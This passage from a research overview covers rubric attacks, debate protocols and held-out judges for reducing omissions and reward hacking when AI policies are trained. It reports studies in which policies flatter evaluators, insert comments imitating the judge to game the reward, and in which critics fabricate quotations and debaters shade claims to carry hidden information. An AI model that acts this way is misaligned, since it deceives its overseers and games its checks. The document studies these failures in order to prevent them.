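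In principle, the critic could name an omission such as "doesn't state the cost of leaving the contract", which is easy to check once someone has thought of it. Whether it learns to do so depends on the checker, because if the checker can only confirm that a statement is false, the critic gets no reward for naming omissions.

Contests like this can also become lopsided. If the critic always finds a failure or never finds one, every answer gets the same score (zero or full marks), so the policy has no higher-scoring answers to learn from.

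*RLAC* reports better results than competing methods on factual writing and computer code, with much less checking, and found that training the critic was essential. Both tasks suit an external checker, which can look up a fact or run a program, so advice and plans would be a harder test.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training a policy on it. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another agent revises the rubric so that the answer fails. A reviewer then checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three consecutive rounds without a change.

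In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer said Paris. The attacker's answer said Paris but put it in Asia, and the revised rubric also checked for that error.

This resembles the second agent that Leike and colleagues hoped for in 2018, which would name whatever a list of checks had left out. Yang and colleagues found that an attacker improves rubrics more by exploiting gaps than by only naming them. They measured how often a rubric gave the higher score to the better of two answers. Rubrics that a model had written in one go did so 70.1% of the time. The figure rose to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and to 77.1% when it had to write a bad answer that passed. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the gain came mainly from better criteria.

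Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 everyday requests. GPT-4.1 compared the policies' answers with those of a reference model, without using the training rubrics. The table shows how often the policies won on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, after a correction for answer length.

| Rubrics used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
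| Written in one go | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| Best competing method | 22.8% | 32.4% | 42.2% |
| Rubric Armor | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

Unlike the tests of Rubric Dropout and MetaRubric, this one measured overall quality. The repaired rubrics did best with all three policies, but their lead over the next-best method was small, especially for Qwen3-4B. The original rubrics also improved every policy, so the repairs had no net harm to undo, and the test doesn't show whether they would have prevented the decline in medicine, where rubrics were much longer.

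The repairs take several rounds of model calls for every rubric, but developers run them only once. A bigger limitation is that the repairs depend entirely on the judge that confirms defects. If the attacker submitted the payroll memo and the judge had no information about the exit charge, it would report no serious defect and the rubric would stay as it was. The rubric is also fixed once training starts, so the policy may still find a gap that the attacker missed.

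### Telling the model who is judging

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) accept that the evaluator is flawed and describe its flaws in each training prompt, such as how easily it is swayed. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training. They hope the model will learn how its answers should depend on the evaluator and extend that pattern to the better one.

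In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had to tell a user whether their answer to a simple addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5 depending on the evaluator. Honesty therefore got the higher reward from some evaluators and flattery from others. Assuming that *s* was spread evenly over that range, a model without information about *s* would get about the same average reward either way.

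Harris and colleagues then told the trained models that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all. Models that had seen accurate descriptions during training wrongly approved answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models that had seen none and 47.6% for models that had seen shuffled descriptions. But the results varied widely between runs, and in three of the nine the model kept flattering the user.

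A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles. Labelling each article with its slant, and later asking the model for unbiased writing, raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. The same model without this training scored 82.0%, so this reversed only part of the drop.

The method takes almost no extra work to add, but neither experiment measured omissions. To reduce omissions with it, developers would have to train the model with some evaluators who notice them and some who don't, and tell the model which are which. For the payroll memo, they would need to know which reviewers had read the contract.

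## Can debate, or a judge kept out of training, expose what critics miss?

A critic can penalise the payroll memo's missing exit charge only if something leads it to look for one. In a debate, a second model is rewarded for finding what the first left out. A judge kept out of training does less, but it can show whether omissions have become more common if it notices them.

### How a debate works

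Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this game:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, so each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

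In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge may know little about either place but can look up the express service.

Bob's first answer left out the passport, but a fact-checker would have found nothing false in it. When Alice points out the problem, she makes a specific claim that the judge can check and Bob can answer. Likewise, an opponent of the payroll memo could write that clause 14 of Supplier B's contract charges £120,000 for returning the records, and the manager would only have to read that clause to check.

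Ordinary training looks for an answer *x* to a question *q* that the judge *H* accepts. A debate with one objection looks for an answer that the judge still accepts after hearing any objection *y*:

$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1.$$

A fixed critic tests an answer only against the objections it raises, while a perfect debate opponent would raise the most damaging one. Real opponents aren't perfect, so debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

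Their own experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and each revealed three pixels to a judge that couldn't see the picture. Neither could lie about a pixel, so the dishonest player could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. After a debate, it sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, so they played this very simple game almost as well as possible.

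Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules caused this, because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest player couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, and a debate can expose such gaps only if its rules let the players point to them.

### When people may omit but not lie

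Economists had already studied a similar problem. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose which chart to show.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between people like this salesman brings out all the relevant facts. They assumed that the information is verifiable, so people can withhold facts but can't usefully invent them. Their answer depends on who is reading:

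- A reader who is strategically sophisticated, and well informed about both the relevant facts and the seller's preferences, may not need competition at all.
- If the reader lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition isn't generally enough. But it can be if the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the reader is trying to advance those parties' welfare.
- In other settings, the reader needs both competition and scepticism.

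An invented example shows how scepticism can work without competition. Suppose exit charges of £0, £40,000, £80,000 and £120,000 are equally common, and a salesman can prove the charge or stay silent. If the manager took silence to mean the average, £60,000, salesmen with a charge of £0 or £40,000 would prove it. Silence would then mean £80,000 or £120,000, which average £100,000, so a salesman with a charge of £80,000 would also prove it. Only a salesman with the highest charge would stay silent, so a manager who follows this reasoning can infer the charge.

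But to find the silence suspicious, the manager has to know that exit charges exist, that the salesman can prove the figure, and that a lower figure helps the sale. Telling an AI judge to assume the worst about anything an answer doesn't mention has the same problem, because somebody has to list what the answer should have mentioned.

That knowledge is less necessary when the parties have opposed interests. The company's current supplier wants to keep the contract, so it has a reason to tell the manager about Supplier B's exit charge. A debate creates the same opposition when one side's win is the other's loss.

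But the two sides have to argue about the right question. If two new suppliers both charge customers £120,000 to leave, neither gains by mentioning the fee, so the manager may choose between them without learning that either choice is hard to reverse. A critic who wins whenever the recommendation is bad would have a reason to mention the fee.

Adding an informed participant can leave a reader worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when proving facts takes resources, one party's disclosures can lead others to disclose less. Word limits might have a similar effect in AI debates, since every point a model makes leaves less space for other points.

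### True claims that mislead together

Debates about complicated questions usually divide an answer into smaller claims and examine one of them. If the claims are all true but together give the wrong impression, an honest debater has no false claim to challenge.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which human debaters ran into this problem. The remedy was to add a question to each round about which answer the round's claims support when taken together. An honest debater can dispute that question instead of an individual claim. With the payroll memo, the opponent could accept every sentence and argue that together the sentences don't justify signing.

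This lets debaters object to misleading framing, but the judge still has to recognise it. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically that a debater can win with acceptable claims while using them for another purpose. They analyse a protocol in which one debater reports a probability at each step of a long calculation and the other can challenge it. The judge rejects a report only if it is wrong by more than a small margin, so the first debater can skew every report slightly without losing.

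The shading can carry information about something unrelated to the question. The amount of information grows with the number of rounds and, until it reaches a ceiling, with the square of the size of the shading. If the shading is half as large, it takes about four times as many rounds to carry the same amount of information.

An adviser could do something similar by rounding every uncertain figure in Supplier B's favour. If the move will take ten to twelve weeks, "ten" is defensible, and so is the low end of every other range. Checking each figure separately would reveal nothing. Holland and colleagues propose checking for deviations that persist across a series of rounds, which would catch this adviser. Their model measures how much information the debate conveys and doesn't test whether it misleads anyone.

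### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error in it, and neither side knows where the error is. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime, though its factors were unknown. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of those claims must be false, but an honest debater couldn't tell which without making substantial progress toward factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, since the honest debater could explain why the error is so hard to find. But they built less obvious arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying.

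Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check ten chosen at random. The judge has a 1% chance of finding the error. The other 99% of the time, all ten steps pass, as they would in a sound argument, so the judge can hardly tell the two apart.

The error here is in one place, but a critic can't confidently point to the passage that contains it, so to the critic it is like a non-local flaw. An honest opponent can say only that something must be wrong somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

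*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the error. One model, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither model can locate the error in an obfuscated argument, the estimator can win by assigning low probabilities that the prover can't reliably challenge.

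With computer code, the estimator can doubt a section that looks risky without finding a bug, and the prover then has to supply tests showing that the section works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. An earlier version of their main theorem contained an error, which they have since corrected.

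The drawback is that some sound arguments lose. Suppose an argument needs twenty independent claims to be true. If the estimator gives each claim a probability of 95%, the chance that they all hold is 36%, but at 99% each it is 82%. The conclusion therefore depends on small differences in probability that are hard to judge, even if every claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest prover can win applies only when the prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in these probabilities. Advice that balances many uncertain considerations may not have a stable argument to support it.

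The first attempt to train models this way went badly. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou argue that the model's small size isn't the only reason, because training may not find the good strategies that the theory describes. But results from such a small model are weak evidence about what larger ones would learn.

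### The medieval lord

Pointing out an omission doesn't help if the judge can't check the claim. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth imagines a medieval lord at war with an enemy who is making gunpowder. To the lord, the process looks like a strange ritual with dung, coal and brimstone. One AI warns that the powder will explode. Another says the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. However long the two argue, the lord can't tell which is right, because he lacks the background knowledge.

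The lord has heard about the danger, unlike the people who build the fusion generator in Wentworth's other example. But each reply about gunpowder may depend on more chemistry the lord doesn't know, whereas the passport dispute ended with a question whose answer the judge could look up.

Wentworth points out that to settle the matter by experiment, the lord would have to mix explosives by following instructions he doesn't understand from an AI he has no reason to trust. A debater might propose a safer test, such as putting a pinch of the enemy's powder on a fire, which would make this dispute easier to resolve. But other dangers have no quick test. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, whose harm would have shown up only in a large trial lasting decades.

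The payroll manager is much better placed than the lord, because the contract is in plain English. Debate therefore seems most useful for exposing omissions that a judge would understand at once but might never have thought to look for.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Debate helps most clearly when the judge can't see the evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments that compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Judges were less accurate with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with debate. In the human version, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured relevant evidence.

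Training the debaters can strengthen the effect. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters chose which parts of a text to show the judge, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after the debaters were trained. The task is a good test for omissions because a debater can quote what its opponent left out. But the debaters had the whole text, so any fact one side omitted was available to the other.

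Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. They studied this harder case, showing the judge the whole task and the proposed answer. A stronger model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed and why, so it could honestly endorse a correct answer. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

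They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule and produce a grid. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge's correct verdicts were based on checking the solution itself.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in macro-F1 | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
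|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

Debate made a clear difference in three of the five pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability. The first result also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

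A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. Where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw the later rebuttals.

These tasks could reveal some omissions. If a program doesn't handle an empty list, a critic can expose the omission by naming an input on which the program fails. But the omission counts only if it makes the program fail a test. A correct program with a misleading explanation would get full marks, and a puzzle's answer is just a grid, with no explanation that could mislead. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could also expose a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal, but they didn't test that or train a policy on the judges' verdicts.

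### Training a policy through debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a critic. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In ordinary training, the judge's verdict was the reward. In debate training, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and got a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected them. The researchers used an answer key only to measure accuracy.

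Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to insert comments that imitated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments, and by 60% of the way through, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than raising it, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop the ordinary training run and would probably go past its peak.

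The critic had two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the solution had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing, and it quibbled about ambiguous wording, which occasionally earned partial credit. The first strategy is direct evidence that debate can train a critic to turn omissions into local claims. But solutions still relied on shortcuts late in training, and the answer key graded only final answers, so the study doesn't show whether explanations became more complete.

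The critic also learned to mislead. Early on, it often agreed that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With a much weaker judge, the critic made up quotations and accused the policy of misreading the question. Letting the policy reply made that judge more accurate.

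A critic rewarded this way may also claim that something is missing when it isn't. The judge can refute "the solution never checks *n* = 0" by rereading the solution, but "the memo ignores an important risk" is much harder to refute if the judge doesn't know which risks are important.

Results differ on whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than no critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). It generated many solutions and critiques and selected those that did best with a judge, without updating any model. An ordinary critic improved accuracy on programming problems, but selecting the strongest critiques added no clear benefit. Choosing among 20 solutions applies far less optimization pressure than a full training run, so a fixed critic may have been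 enough there but too weak for Kenton and colleagues' policy.

### Judges whose verdicts never enter training

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, checking the policy against an answer key kept out of training showed that it was getting worse while its reward increased. Advice, reports and plans have no answer key, so developers need a substitute.

A rubric-free judge, which reversed the verdict in the medical experiments, can reveal padding, a slanted tone or a buried recommendation by comparing answers from before and after training. It is less useful if both answers leave out the same thing. For example, a judge comparing two payroll memos that both omit the exit charge may not notice the omission.

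Experts can bring in knowledge that isn't in either answer. Before reading the memo, someone who has negotiated payroll contracts would ask about the cost of leaving. But experts are slow and expensive, so they can usually assess only a sample.

Developers can get wider coverage by asking experts to write criteria and having a model apply them. The experts should have had no part in writing the training rubric. If one model writes both the rubric and the criteria, it will probably omit the same things from each. Physicians' criteria exposed the decline in medical advice because they were written separately from the rubric.

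A held-out judge can detect a shift but can't correct one without influencing training. If developers turn its verdicts into a reward, the policy starts learning what that judge overlooks. Having the judge compare whole answers doesn't prevent this. Kenton and colleagues found that the policy exploited the judge even faster when its reward depended on which of two solutions the judge preferred than when the judge scored solutions one at a time.

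Developers can instead use the judge's findings to diagnose the problem. If the findings show that answers often omit costs, developers can teach the training critic to look for costs. This passes on much less information than thousands of individual verdicts would, but the same judge's later scores will still look somewhat better than they should, because developers will have targeted the omissions it caught while the ones it missed remain uncounted.

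### Choosing between models also uses up a judge

A judge that never supplies a reward can still lose its independence, because developers often save many versions of a model and release the one that the held-out judge rates highest. Choosing one version out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information from the judge. That is far less than a training run can get from 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts, but it adds up if developers consult the same judge for every decision.

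Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and the judge's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. If the errors are random, the only harm in choosing the top-scoring version is that it looks better than it is. But if the judge overlooks omissions, it will tend to choose a version that omits more.

Arcadia Alignment's experiment shows that selection alone can reduce accuracy. On ten programming problems, choosing the solution that a judge scored highest, out of as many as 20, increased the judge's confidence in the solutions but made the solutions less accurate. On visual puzzles, the same procedure improved accuracy by about 20 points, so the harm depends on what the judge gets wrong. The experiment selected a solution separately for each problem, which applies much more pressure than picking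 one version of a model for all of them.

Developers can limit the damage by choosing a model with one judge and scoring it with a second judge that they use only once. The second judge helps only if its weaknesses differ from the first's.

### When judges share a blind spot

Two AI judges may agree because they are both right or because they miss the same things. The invented usage policies, for example, fooled both the gold judge and GPT-4.1.

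Such agreement can be misleading. Suppose that training reduces local errors from 40 to 10 per hundred answers but increases omissions from 20 to 60, so the total rises from 60 flaws to 70. A held-out judge that catches 90% of local errors and 10% of omissions would count 38 flaws before training and 15 afterwards. By its count, training would have removed more than half of the flaws, and a second judge with the same weakness would agree.

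Planted omissions can reveal this weakness. Developers take complete answers, remove something important, smooth over the gap, and record how often the judge notices. They also need untouched answers, because a judge that complains about everything would otherwise look excellent. If the judge flags a share *c* of the answers with a planted omission and a share *f* of the complete ones, and it flags a share *q* of the policy's answers, the estimated share of answers with a serious omission is

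$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{c-f}.$$

Suppose the share of answers with omissions rises from 20% to 60% during training, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of complete answers. A judge that catches 10% of omissions would flag 6% of answers before training and 8% afterwards, which looks like almost no change. A judge that catches 60% of omissions would flag 16% before and 38% afterwards.

The formula recovers the true figures in both cases, but only if the measurements are precise. With 500 answers after training, and *c* and *f* known exactly, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 points for the better judge and 24 points for the worse one. Planted omissions are therefore mainly useful for finding a judge that can detect omissions, because no correction can make up for a judge that rarely detects them.

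Fan and Yoon ran this kind of test on the judges used in training. They deleted content from answers, and the judges usually still gave credit for it. Developers testing a judge kept out of training should repeat the test on answers from the trained policy, because a judge may notice a gap in the original model's plain answers but overlook it in longer or more confident ones.

Planted omissions probably still make a judge look better than it is, because the trained policy's own omissions have already got past a critic and the planted ones haven't. People can also only plant omissions they have thought of. They can delete the exit charge from a memo that mentions it, but if nobody has considered extending the present contract, there is no sentence about it to delete.
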